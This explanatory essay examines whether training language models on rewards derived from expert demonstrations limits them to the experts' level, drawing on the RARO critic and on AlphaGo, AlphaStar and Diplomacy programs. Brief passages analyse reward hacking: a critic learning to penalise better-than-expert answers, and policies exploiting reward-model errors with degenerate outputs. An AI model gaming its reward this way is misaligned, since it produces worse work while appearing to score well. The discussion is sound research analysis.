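In an earlier version, the critic judged each answer alone. As the policy improved, the critic began to guess, which made the reward very noisy. Comparing two answers gives the critic a reference, and the tie option lets it avoid guessing when it can't tell them apart. For the mathematical tasks, the critic receives a reward of 1 for naming the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for naming the policy's. It therefore does best to declare a tie unless it is more than 55 percent sure which answer is the expert's. The policy receives 1 if the critic names its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026), which uses RARO as a baseline,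 also credits the tie option with keeping the critic useful as the policy approaches the expert.

After about 150 training steps, the critic declared a tie roughly 70 percent of the time. With a small model on DeepMath, the full method reached 41.3 percent accuracy. Accuracy was 38.6 percent without the tie option, 36.9 percent when the critic judged answers one at a time, and 35.4 percent when the critic trained only on the policy's latest answers. In that last case, the policy could cycle through a few tricks that the critic had forgotten, so Cai and colleagues normally draw half of the critic's examples from a store of old answers.

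On the number puzzles, RARO scored 54.4 percent, close to the 57.7 percent reached with a verifier, while supervised fine-tuning scored 40.7. On DeepMath, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.5 percent with RARO and 66.2 with a verifier. The gap might be wider there because the answers are hard for the critic to check. Cai and colleagues point out that checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem from scratch.

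They also trained models to write poems, where no verifier exists. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the results with published poems and preferred the model's poems 25 percent of the time, versus 5.9 percent for poems from a model trained with supervised fine-tuning. The size of the improvement suggests that the critic's judgments carried some information about quality as GPT-5 rates it, though GPT-5's ratings are not an independent standard of poetry.

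This critic can't penalise the fraction solution to 3, 3, 8 and 8 for a chain of thought full of thirds, because it never sees the chain of thought. Its instructions for the number puzzles also ask which answer is correct and don't mention experts. In an example that Cai and colleagues print, the critic works out both expressions, finds that only one makes 24, and chooses it. If it did the same for the fraction solution, it would find both answers correct and probably declare a tie. The policy earns 0.6 for a tie, compared with 1 for beating the expert and 0 for being recognised.

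Cai and colleagues also used the trained critic to run knockout tournaments between several of the policy's answers to the same question. With 16 answers per question, the largest model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8 to 68.4 percent. The policy wrote all the competing answers, so the critic can't have succeeded by telling the expert's answers from the policy's. It must have responded to something correlated with correctness.

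### What a better answer than the expert's would earn

The critic is instructed to choose the better answer, or the correct one, but it is rewarded for naming the expert's. These conflict when the policy writes an answer that is visibly better than the expert's. If the critic chooses that answer, the policy receives a reward of 1 and the critic receives nothing. After enough cases like this, the critic can learn that the better answer is probably the policy's and mark it down. Cai and colleagues don't test for this, but their numbers can be used to predict when it should happen.

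Take only those pairs in which the critic can see that one answer is better, and suppose it has no other clue to who wrote which. Let f be the share of these pairs in which the better answer is the expert's. The critic earns f on average if it always names the better answer, 1 − f if it always names the worse one, and 0.55 if it always declares a tie. Its best choice, and the policy's resulting reward, depend on f:

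| Share of pairs in which the expert's answer is better | Critic's best choice | Policy's reward for a better answer | Policy's reward for a worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 55% | Name the better answer | 1 | 0 |
| 45% to 55% | Declare a tie | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Below 45% | Name the worse answer | 0 | 1 |

On this reasoning, a policy earns the most for a better-than-expert answer while it is still worse than the expert overall. The reward for quality disappears when the two are about equal, and becomes a penalty if the policy surpasses the expert. The critics' objection therefore holds for where training ends up, but not for any individual answer along the way. A novel solution can earn the maximum reward as long as solutions like it are rare.

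The actual critic could reward good work either more or less than the calculation suggests. It starts as a general language model instructed to look for quality, and half its examples come from the store of old answers, most of which are presumably worse than the expert's. Both would tend to keep it rewarding quality for some time after the policy had matched the expert. But if the policy's poems shared some recognisable habit, the critic could use it to identify them from the start, and even the better ones would get no reward.

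Developers who have a verifier can avoid the reversal by using it alongside the critic. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines verifiable rewards with human demonstrations, and contrasts this with RARO, where "the discriminator replaces the verifier entirely". Another method, VARL, multiplies the critic's score by the verifier's, according to *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026). A wrong answer then earns nothing, however expert it looks, but a correct answer may still earn less if its style is unfamiliar. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* itself proposes a method without a verifier. The only reward is the probability that a trained judge gives to an answer being the reference, so the method is exposed to the same conflict as RARO.

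### Where the expert answers came from

Most of these datasets don't include an expert who can be beaten, so experiments on them can't show that a learner stops at the expert's level.

| Method and dataset | Source of the expert answers | Are they correct? | Score with this reward | Score with an outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, mathematics | DeepSeek R1 | Supposed to be | 27.6 | 24.5 |
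| Zhou and colleagues, mixed subjects | A web-based collection, filtered by a language model | Mostly, presumably | 67.2 | 65.9 |
| Fanconi and colleagues, GSM8K | People | Yes | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| Fanconi and colleagues, MedReason | Language models, with checks by doctors | Treated as correct | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| Fanconi and colleagues, MMLU-Pro | Language models | Treated as correct | 50.6 | 53.5 |
| Cai and colleagues, number puzzles | GPT-5, without the puzzles it failed | Yes | 54.4 | 57.7 |
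| Cai and colleagues, DeepMath | The dataset's own answer key | Yes | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Cai and colleagues, poems | Published poets | Not applicable | 25% of comparisons won | None |

*Scores are percentages for the largest model in each case, except that the results from Fanconi and colleagues are for Qwen2.5-7B and the puzzle results are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.*

The problem is clearest in the number puzzles. GPT-5 supplied the solutions, and Cai and colleagues removed every puzzle it couldn't solve. The expert in the resulting data is never wrong, so no policy could do better. RARO's result is good evidence that a critic can learn to replace a verifier when all the demonstrations are correct, but it doesn't show what the critic would do if some were wrong.

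The narrow gap between RARO and the verifier also isn't evidence for or against a ceiling on imitation at the expert's level. A learner that scores 57.5 percent against an answer key that is always right is still below that level, perhaps because the critic made mistakes or because training needed longer. Cai and colleagues found that RARO took more steps than a verifier to reach a similar score on the number puzzles.

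The remaining cases come closer to a proper test but still fall short. Deng and colleagues say their method starts from solutions that reach the correct answer, but they report excluding mathematics data only for formatting, so some of R1's mistakes may have remained. The student was too weak for this to matter. Zhou and colleagues probably had some wrong reference answers too, and they rightly tested on separate exams. But they don't report how many references were wrong, and nobody knows how the people who wrote them would have scored on the exams. In the poetry case, a policy can beat the poets in GPT-5's judgment, but this one lost three-quarters of the time.

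### The missing test with fallible experts

A direct test would use a demonstrator who is often wrong, leave the wrong answers in, and score the learner with a verifier that wasn't used to train it. The number puzzles would work well for testing RARO. Cai and colleagues' small model reached 57.7 percent with a verifier, so a demonstrator who solved 40 percent would leave plenty of room for the learner to do better. The researchers would train one copy of the model on this demonstrator's answers using RARO and another using the verifier. The second copy would show that the model can exceed 40 percent.

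The earlier calculation gives a prediction for this experiment. Suppose the critic judges answers only on correctness and adapts perfectly to the policy's current answers, and the policy's successes are unrelated to the demonstrator's. The critic will then reward correct answers over wrong ones until the policy solves about 35 percent of the puzzles. Between 35 and 45 percent it will rate all answers as ties, and above 45 percent it will start to favour wrong answers. If the policy stopped improving between 35 and 45 percent, the ceiling would hold in practice as well as in theory. If the policy reached 55 percent, the critic would have kept rewarding correct answers after this no longer improved its own performance.

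Without training a new policy, the researchers could give RARO's existing critic pairs in which the policy's answer is right and the expert's is wrong, and see which answer it picks. If it picks the expert's, they could continue training it on such pairs and count how many it takes before it picks the policy's.

R-AIRL and VeriFree would need problems with a single right answer, and the kind of mistakes the demonstrator makes would matter as well as the number. Suppose the demonstrator always uses method A, which is right 60 percent of the time, while method B is right 90 percent of the time. If the demonstrator's mistakes are random slips that rarely produce the same wrong answer twice, a policy using A will agree with the demonstrator on about 36 percent of problems (0.6 × 0.6), and a policy using B on about 54 percent (0.9 × 0.6). A reward for agreement then favours B, and the policy can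 surpass the demonstrator. But if A has a flaw that gives the same wrong answer every time, the reward favours A, because a policy using A will agree with the demonstrator on every problem, while one using B will agree on at most 70 percent, even if all of its own mistakes match the demonstrator's.

A good experiment would therefore include one demonstrator who is careless and another who is consistently mistaken. The person who never thinks of using fractions is the second kind, which seems closer to what the critics of imitation have in mind. Expert financial analysts may well share a blind spot from their professional training. Researchers could look for this effect by training the learner on old forecasts and using the known outcomes only to score the learner and the analysts at the end.

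## What AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero show

Go, a board game in which two players compete to control more of the board, has large records of expert play and rules that decide who won. The experiments on language models had neither. Even the best human players make mistakes, so a program has room to surpass them, and a match shows whether it has. DeepMind's Go programs are therefore good evidence about whether learning from experts limits a system to their level. They are less direct evidence about rewards learned from experts, because every version of AlphaGo, including those that began with human games, also learned from winning and losing.

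### AlphaGo

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes training the original AlphaGo in stages. The first stage trained a neural network to predict the human player's next move in 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network was right 57 percent of the time on new positions. This stage resembles supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, in that neither rewards the model for succeeding.

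They then copied the network and trained the copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played full games against earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. This reward did not depend on what a human would have played. Once the copy had improved, they had it play millions of games against itself and trained another network, the value network, to predict the winner from a single position.

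During a match, AlphaGo combined its networks in a tree search, which tries out possible continuations in simulation. At each point a simulation follows the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through that move, and u is a bonus that encourages the program to try other moves:

u ∝ P / (1 + N).

N is the number of times the search has already tried the move, and P is the probability that a network assigns to the move. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it with the value network and with a quick playout to the end of the game. After many simulations, it plays the move it tried most often.

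DeepMind used the original network, trained on human moves, to suggest moves during AlphaGo's search. A copy trained on game results was the stronger player, but the human-trained network worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo therefore relied on what it had learned from human moves during its matches as well as at the start of its training.

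AlphaGo still beat top human players. In October 2015, it defeated the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. In March 2016, a larger version defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. In the second game against Lee, which AlphaGo won, its 37th move was so unusual that professional commentators at first suspected a mistake. DeepMind later reported that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in ten thousand.

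The bonus formula shows how a program guided by human habits can play such a move. Suppose the human-trained network gives a popular move a probability of 0.5 and the unusual move a probability of 0.0001. The popular move's bonus starts out 5,000 times larger, but it shrinks each time the search tries that move. After about 5,000 tries, it is no larger than the untried move's bonus. From then on, simulated results matter more than the initial probabilities. The human-trained network affects how soon the search considers a move, much as a reference penalty makes an unfamiliar answer harder to reach without ruling it out.

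### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's next published system used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a single network whose random settings produced random play. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate v of who will win. The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. The share of simulations that went to each move becomes a target, π, and the winner of the game becomes a target, z. Training then reduces

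(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small term that keeps the network's settings from growing too large.

The second part of this formula is an imitation objective, which raises the log-probability of a demonstrator's moves, just as supervised fine-tuning does. Here the demonstrator is the program's own search, which usually chooses much better moves than the network does alone. As the network learns to match the search, the search also improves because it uses the network. AlphaGo Zero's demonstrator therefore kept getting better, whereas SPIN trained its model toward a fixed set of responses and could take it no further than matching them. AlphaGo Zero's scheme later inspired proposals for supervising AI systems.

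In Go, the improvement comes from the rules. They determine which positions can follow from a move and who has won at the end, so the search can use them to correct the network's errors. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when choosing moves without search and 5,185 with it. A player rated 200 points higher should win about 75 percent of games.

AlphaGo Zero could also have kept playing the same kinds of moves without discovering better ones. To prevent this, DeepMind added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search during self-play. This gave every legal move some chance of being tried, and the search could still reject moves that led to bad results.

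After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11.

| Version | Starting point | Human-designed features and quick playouts | Elo rating | Result against humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games | Yes | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
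| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | Yes | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | Yes | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Random play | No | 5,185 | None reported |

### How much of the gain came from dropping human games

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, but the two systems differed in much more than their use of human games, and AlphaGo Lee was also based partly on reinforcement learning. Many people still judged the value of human data by this result. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took it as a sign that reinforcement learning can produce far stronger systems than human expertise can.

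AlphaGo Master helps separate the effects of the differences between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. It used the same type of network, reinforcement learning method and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. Like AlphaGo Lee, however, it began with supervised learning from human games and used human-designed features and quick playouts. Master's rating was 1,119 points higher than AlphaGo Lee's, and AlphaGo Zero's was another 327 points higher. More than three-quarters of the total gain therefore came between AlphaGo Lee and Master, both of which started by learning from human games.

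Network design probably explains much of the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of self-play games. Switching to a residual network, a more modern design, added over 600 Elo points. Using one network for both moves and evaluations, instead of two, added about another 600. These gains came from a separate test, so they can't simply be subtracted from the gap, but they are large enough that AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win doesn't show how much human games had held AlphaGo Lee back.

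The 327-point Elo gap between Master and AlphaGo Zero is better evidence that starting from human games did some harm. A gap of that size predicts that AlphaGo Zero would win about 87 percent of games against Master, and it won 89 percent. But DeepMind removed the human games, the human-designed features and the playouts together. Any of these might have held Master back, and one might even have helped it.

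Starting from human games may have given Master a lower maximum strength than AlphaGo Zero, but Master still won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. A learner that starts from human games can therefore go far beyond human play if its reward is winning.

### Training on human moves and training on results

In the comparison most relevant to imitation, which got less attention than the matches, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games from an online server. They used the same training formula, but the network learned to predict the human's move instead of the search's choice, and they gave less weight to predicting the winner. Both networks then played with the help of search.

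The human-trained network was better at predicting human moves. On a set of professional games, it gave the highest probability to the professional's move 54.3 percent of the time, compared with 49.0 percent for the network from AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. But AlphaGo Zero, which learned through self-play, was the stronger player within 24 hours of starting from random moves, and was much stronger by the end of the run.

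A reward for agreeing with professionals would have ranked the human-trained network above AlphaGo Zero, even though AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player. This is an example of the critics' objection that anyone can check. The paper is less clear about which network was better at predicting who would win professional games. Silver and colleagues say in the text that the human-trained network was better, but in their table of results AlphaGo Zero has the lower average squared error, 0.177 against 0.207.

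The human-trained network learned mostly from amateur games, which weakens the comparison. Some of its disadvantage may come from the quality of those games rather than from imitation itself. A network trained only on professional games might have played better, although far fewer such games exist. AlphaGo Zero could also generate as many games as its computing power allowed.

AlphaGo Zero's play did not move steadily away from human play as it got stronger. The larger network from the 40-day run matched the professionals' moves 51.3 percent of the time, more often than the weaker three-day network. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many standard professional corner sequences before it came to prefer some new variations. A player that starts with random moves has to become much more like a professional before it can become better than one. A reward for resembling professionals would therefore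 have been useful for much of that improvement but misleading near the end.

For the original AlphaGo, one network was trained on human moves, and an exact copy of it was then trained to win. When the two played each other without search, the copy won more than 80 percent of the games. Changing the reward was therefore enough to produce a much stronger player from the same human-trained starting point.

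Some of that advantage may have come from more consistent play instead of new ideas. Both networks chose moves at random according to the probabilities they assigned, so the human-trained one sometimes played moves it rated as unlikely. The copy probably did this less often, because reinforcement learning concentrates probability on a few good moves. A fairer test would also have had the human-trained network always play its most probable move. If it had done much better that way, the copy's advantage would be weaker evidence that rewarding wins had taught it anything humans didn't know.

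Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, makes a similar comparison for language models in a lecture transcribed as *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* (2026). He shows the ratings of a Go player trained to imitate experts and one trained by reinforcement learning, and says that researchers are rediscovering the same thing in open-ended problem solving. The comparison fits models trained on checkable answers best. A language model trained on a reward derived from imitation also uses reinforcement learning, but its reward doesn't come from a result equivalent to winning a game.

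### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero with most of the Go-specific parts removed. AlphaGo Zero had drawn eight training examples from each position, because a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. AlphaZero did not do this, and it used nearly the same settings to learn chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

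The 2017 paper reports that AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after eight hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generating the games. The final version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, gives 30 hours for the same milestone and 13 days for the full training run. Neither comparison was with Master, a much stronger version of AlphaGo.

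AlphaZero also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, winning 61 percent of their games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this as a slight advantage and calls it more surprising that one design could learn three such different games. Neither program had used human games, so their match does not test whether human data is harmful. On that question, AlphaZero mainly adds evidence that learning without human examples works in more than one game.

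In chess, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6 against Stockfish, a leading program that evaluated positions using features designed by strong human players. AlphaZero also independently discovered the most common human openings and played them often. Stockfish was far better than any human long before AlphaZero existed. The human knowledge in its evaluation had not limited it to human strength, because it could search some 60 million positions a second. AlphaZero searched about a thousandth as many and still won, so the quality of the evaluation mattered too.

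### An AlphaGo trained on human ratings

A thought experiment by Karpathy is closer to the dispute over reasoning rewards. In his August 2024 post *RLHF is just barely RL*, he asks what would have happened if DeepMind had trained AlphaGo with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores.

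Karpathy imagines training AlphaGo on human preferences. Raters would choose the Go position they liked better from each pair. A reward model would learn to predict their choices from perhaps 100,000 comparisons, and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions that scored well. Karpathy expects the result to be poor for two reasons. The raters' impressions might be wrong, since a position can look good and still lose. Reinforcement learning would also find strange positions, unlike any the raters had seen, that happened to get very high scores from the reward model.

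He considers the second problem much worse. In language models, he writes, it can lead to answers that only repeat the word "the", because the reward model scores them highly. Developers can add such answers to the reward model's training data, but the policy will find others, so developers stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

If the raters consistently underrate a good kind of position, a well-trained policy will avoid it and remain limited by their judgment. If the policy instead exploits errors in the reward model, it may become worse than the raters, or even worse than when it started, which is a different failure from reaching the limits of human expertise. Methods like RARO try to reduce exploitation by retraining the critic along with the policy, but this doesn't provide independent evidence of which answers are better.

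Chess programs are a reason not to generalize from the thought experiment. Before AlphaZero, the best ones combined human ideas about good positions with deep search, and beat every human. A rough evaluation can produce excellent play if the program searches far enough ahead. But Silver and colleagues note in the original AlphaGo paper that this approach had not been effective in Go, where judging a position is much harder. Karpathy's prediction is therefore more convincing for Go than for chess.

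Karpathy also says ratings can be preferable to demonstrations because someone who struggles to write a good poem about paperclips may easily choose the best of several.

In the nearest Go equivalent of RARO, the critic would compare a professional's move with the program's move in the same position. With an ideal critic, the program would end up copying professional play, including its mistakes. AlphaGo's network trained on human games was trained for much the same goal, so it is a better guide than AlphaGo itself to how such a program would play.

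### Whether imitation is a temporary aid

Some people who work on AI safety see the Go programs as part of a broader pattern, in which developers first use human examples to get reinforcement learning started and later find that they don't need them. They also cite DreamerV3, which learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations, and AlphaProof. They expect language models to follow the same pattern, and worry that safety researchers have stopped planning for systems that learn like AlphaZero.

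The examples only partly fit this account. AlphaGo already combined self-play with learning from human games, and AlphaGo Zero then used self-play alone. DreamerV3 used no demonstrations, but its designers gave it a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond and made blocks easier to break. AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model and learned from problems that humans had written, so in that respect it resembles AlphaGo more than AlphaZero. Human examples also made learners stronger in StarCraft and Diplomacy, where self-play alone is less dependable.

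Go also suits self-play unusually well. Its rules define every possible game and determine who wins, so a program can generate as many valid games as its computing power allows. A model that writes financial analyses can't simulate how markets will respond nearly as accurately, and scoring its own analyses would give it no new information about the markets.

Where it holds, this pattern suggests that developers can sometimes drop human examples as a starting point once they have a good outcome reward and a way to generate experience. But if the reward comes from those examples, the policy has no reward to learn from without them.

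### A language model that learned Go

The language model LoGos shows why the source of a reward matters. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to build a general model that could play Go and explain its moves in words. They started with Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

Ma and colleagues collected positions from over 5 million games by strong amateurs and professionals. KataGo, a Go program that learned through self-play, analysed about 10 million of these positions and listed its preferred moves, their likely continuations and the chances of winning. The researchers turned this analysis into written examples. They fine-tuned language models on these examples, human commentary on Go, and chains of thought from mathematics, programming and other subjects. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the models' choice of the next move.

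On a test of 1,000 positions, the larger model chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.6 percent of the time. A program that imitates top amateur and professional players did so 87.8 percent of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34.3 percent. Ma and colleagues conclude that LoGos plays at a professional level. Strong amateurs who reviewed a sample of its answers judged 96.5 percent of the moves correct but only about 55 percent of the explanations.

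The expert examples were essential. When Ma and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to ordinary language models, accuracy improved but stalled below the 67.4 percent scored by a program that imitates beginners. Accuracy also stalled below 50 percent when the initial examples gave only the next move, without analysis. These results suggest that language models still need a human or expert start, at least at this scale and with this reward.

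Like AlphaGo, LoGos combined expert examples with reinforcement learning, but its reward didn't come from winning games. The model predicted a single move and its chance of winning, and the reward depended on how closely these agreed with KataGo's analysis. KataGo's top-ranked move earned up to 1 point, its second- or third-ranked move up to 0.8, and the rest of its top ten up to 0.6. LoGos therefore doesn't show that combining expert examples with reinforcement learning lets a model surpass its teachers, as AlphaGo did.

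This reward is based on imitating KataGo, which is much stronger than human professionals, so it can make a language model stronger than them too. But any legal move outside KataGo's top ten earns 0.1 when the answer is in the right format, whether the move is a blunder or an improvement that KataGo missed. Letting the model finish its games and rewarding wins, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo, would remove that limit.

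## Games in which human examples made learners stronger

Two Go programs that play at random still finish their game with a winner, so they can learn from each game. In StarCraft II, a beginner program can play for a very long time without finding anything that works. In Diplomacy, a program needs the cooperation of people whose habits it can't discover by playing against itself. In both games, programs that learned from human games did much better than similar programs that didn't.

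### Build orders as rewards in StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a real-time video game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings, raise armies and try to destroy each other's bases. Players see only part of what their opponent is doing, and at each step they have about 10²⁶ possible actions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained a program called AlphaStar to play the game.

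AlphaStar began with supervised learning, first on 971,000 games by players in the top 22 percent and then on 16,000 winning games at a much higher level. After that it learned by reinforcement learning, playing against many of its own current and past versions. It received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

AlphaStar also received rewards for following human strategies. The researchers drew a human game at random and gave AlphaStar a summary of it, with the first 20 buildings and units in order and a list of everything the player had at any point in the game. One reward depended on how many changes it would take to turn AlphaStar's build order into the human's (the edit distance). Another depended on how many entries differed between their lists of units and buildings (the Hamming distance). Each reward was active a quarter of the time. Throughout this phase, AlphaStar also received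 a reference penalty for moving away from the policy it had learned from human games.

These rewards are the closest precedent in games for a reward derived from imitation, since they measure resemblance to a human's strategy whether or not that strategy wins. But they covered only the outline of a game, so AlphaStar still had to learn how to fight. They also applied only when AlphaStar had a summary to follow. In other training games, and in its final test against people, it had no summary and could choose its own strategy.

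Vinyals and colleagues use an example to explain why a reward for winning was not enough. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units. To switch to aircraft, it must make a long, exact series of decisions about what to build, then use the aircraft with some skill. If it builds them but uses them clumsily, it will lose more often than before, so training pushes it back to ground units. Random variation would have to get thousands of steps right before the program discovered that aircraft could win. A reward for following a human's build order gives the program credit for building aircraft even while it is losing with them, so it has time to learn how to use them. The program can then learn from the reward for winning whether aircraft are worth building.

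In a smaller experiment with one map, one of the game's three factions and a fixed amount of training, Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each use of human games contributed:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Supervised learning only | 936 |
| Supervised learning, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the reference penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus the strategy summaries and their rewards | 1,540 |

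On this scale, a player that does nothing is rated 0 and the easiest opponent supplied with the game is rated 418. When trained without human games, AlphaStar was rated below that opponent, although a much longer training run might have changed that.

Reinforcement learning from a human starting point added only 84 points to supervised learning, and the reference penalty added a surprisingly large 380 more. In the example of the demonstrator with methods A and B, a penalty of this kind kept the policy away from the better method. Here it seems to have stopped the policy from settling too early on a few strategies and forgetting the rest. Vinyals and colleagues say that their use of human data maintained a wide variety of strategies throughout training.

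DeepMind then entered AlphaStar anonymously in the game's official online ranking system. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three factions and rated above 99.8 percent of ranked players. The version trained only by supervised learning had rated above 84 percent of them.

AlphaStar, however, did not clearly surpass the best players it learned from. Its supervised training ended with 16,000 games from players rated above 6,200. Supervised learning brought it to an average rating of 3,699, and reinforcement learning raised that to about 6,050. An earlier version won all ten of its games against two professionals, but it could see more of the map at once and faced looser limits on how often it could act.

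The results also don't show how strong AlphaStar could have become with the strategy rewards alone, because every version trained by reinforcement learning was also rewarded for winning. They show that an imitation-derived reward can help a learner find strategies it would otherwise miss, provided that it also receives a separate signal of which ones succeed.

Hand-written rewards can also supply this sort of help. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, another complex video game, learned without human games and defeated a professional team, but its designers wrote rewards to guide it towards winning. StarCraft researchers have continued to use human games. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* describes a 2025 system whose language models learned from human demonstrations, and *Play Like Champions* (2026) still calls the challenge of such games "only partially addressed" by reinforcement learning.

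### Self-play and human conventions in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Only one player can win outright, but winning almost always takes cooperation, because a unit can support another player's attack or defence. In the no-press version players cannot talk, so they must work out one another's intentions from their moves.

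Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA without human games. They first tried it on a two-player variant, France against Austria, which keeps the full game's map and almost all its rules. In 26 games against top players of the variant, DORA took 78 percent of the points after a correction for luck.

In the full game, a player who is as good as the other six will average one-seventh of the points, or 14.3 percent. DORA scored below that, at 11.0 percent, when it played with six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games. SearchBot scored only 1.1 percent when it played with six copies of DORA. DORA scored 22.8 percent against six copies of a weaker program trained on human games, so it could still do well against some human-like play.

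In a balanced game between two players with directly opposed interests, a program that has fully converged through self-play will not lose on average, however its opponent plays, so it doesn't need data on how people usually play. Self-play offers no such guarantee in a game with seven players who need each other's help.

Suppose two allies want to take a province, and one must attack while the other supports. Under convention A the western player attacks, and under convention B the eastern player does. The attack succeeds only if both follow the same convention. A program trained by self-play may settle on either one, because both always work when it plays with copies of itself. If people follow A 95 percent of the time, a program that has settled on B will succeed with them only 5 percent of the time.

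DORA seems to have had this problem with other versions of itself as well as with human-like programs. The researchers trained it a second time from a different random start. One version scored 7.5 percent when it played against six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2 percent when the roles were reversed.

### Staying close to human play

A system that first learns from human games does not reliably keep human conventions as it continues training. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network on more than 150,000 human games of Diplomacy and then trained it further through self-play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the self-play led to a breakdown in cooperation.

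Jacob and colleagues instead applied a reference penalty each time their program searched for a move. The program, piKL-HedgeBot, maximises its expected score minus λ times its KL divergence from a network trained on human games. In the example with two conventions, the penalty is about 0.05λ for always following A and about 3λ for always following B. Since both earn the same score in self-play, even a small λ makes A the better choice.

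With a fairly strong penalty, λ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much. With a much weaker penalty, λ = 0.001, it scored slightly higher than the same kind of search without a penalty, and predicted human moves better. So a little pressure towards human play made the program stronger. But all its opponents were other programs, and several had learned from human games, which may have favoured a human-like player.

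*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, used the penalty during self-play training as well as during matches. Its program, Diplodocus, models the other players as having a range of λ values, from 0.0001 to 0.1 in most match settings, so that some stick closely to typical human play and others mostly pursue the score. After the opening turn, Diplodocus itself plays with the smallest of these values. It therefore uses human games mainly to predict what other players will do, and is fairly free to depart from human habits in its own moves.

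They tested it among a varied group of programs and then in a tournament where each game had one program and six people. The people knew that a program was playing but not which player it was.

| Program | Use of human games | Average score among programs | Average score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point | 15% | Not entered |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point, and a fixed source of candidate moves in self-play | 20% | Not entered |
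| BRBot | Exact model of the other six players | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty, with stronger pressure towards human play in training | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty, with weaker pressure for some players in training | 29% | 26% |

In Diplomacy, starting from human games raised the score by only about two points, based on the results for DORA and DNVI. The programs improved much more when human games continued to influence self-play. Similarly, reinforcement learning improved AlphaStar little beyond supervised learning until the researchers added a penalty for departing from human play.

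The tournament had 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo rating, a person second, Diplodocus-Low third and DORA 32nd. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too large to conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. With 50 games per program, Diplodocus-High's 27 percent had a standard error of 4 points. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to attribute to chance.

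BRBot's result helps explain why Diplodocus allows for different kinds of players. BRBot trained against opponents that played exactly like the imitation network, which makes bad moves more often than people do. A program trained against too many blunders will rely on mistakes that its human opponents don't make. Diplodocus models people as trying to win in recognisably human ways, which is probably more accurate.

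### Weaknesses that self-play left in Go programs

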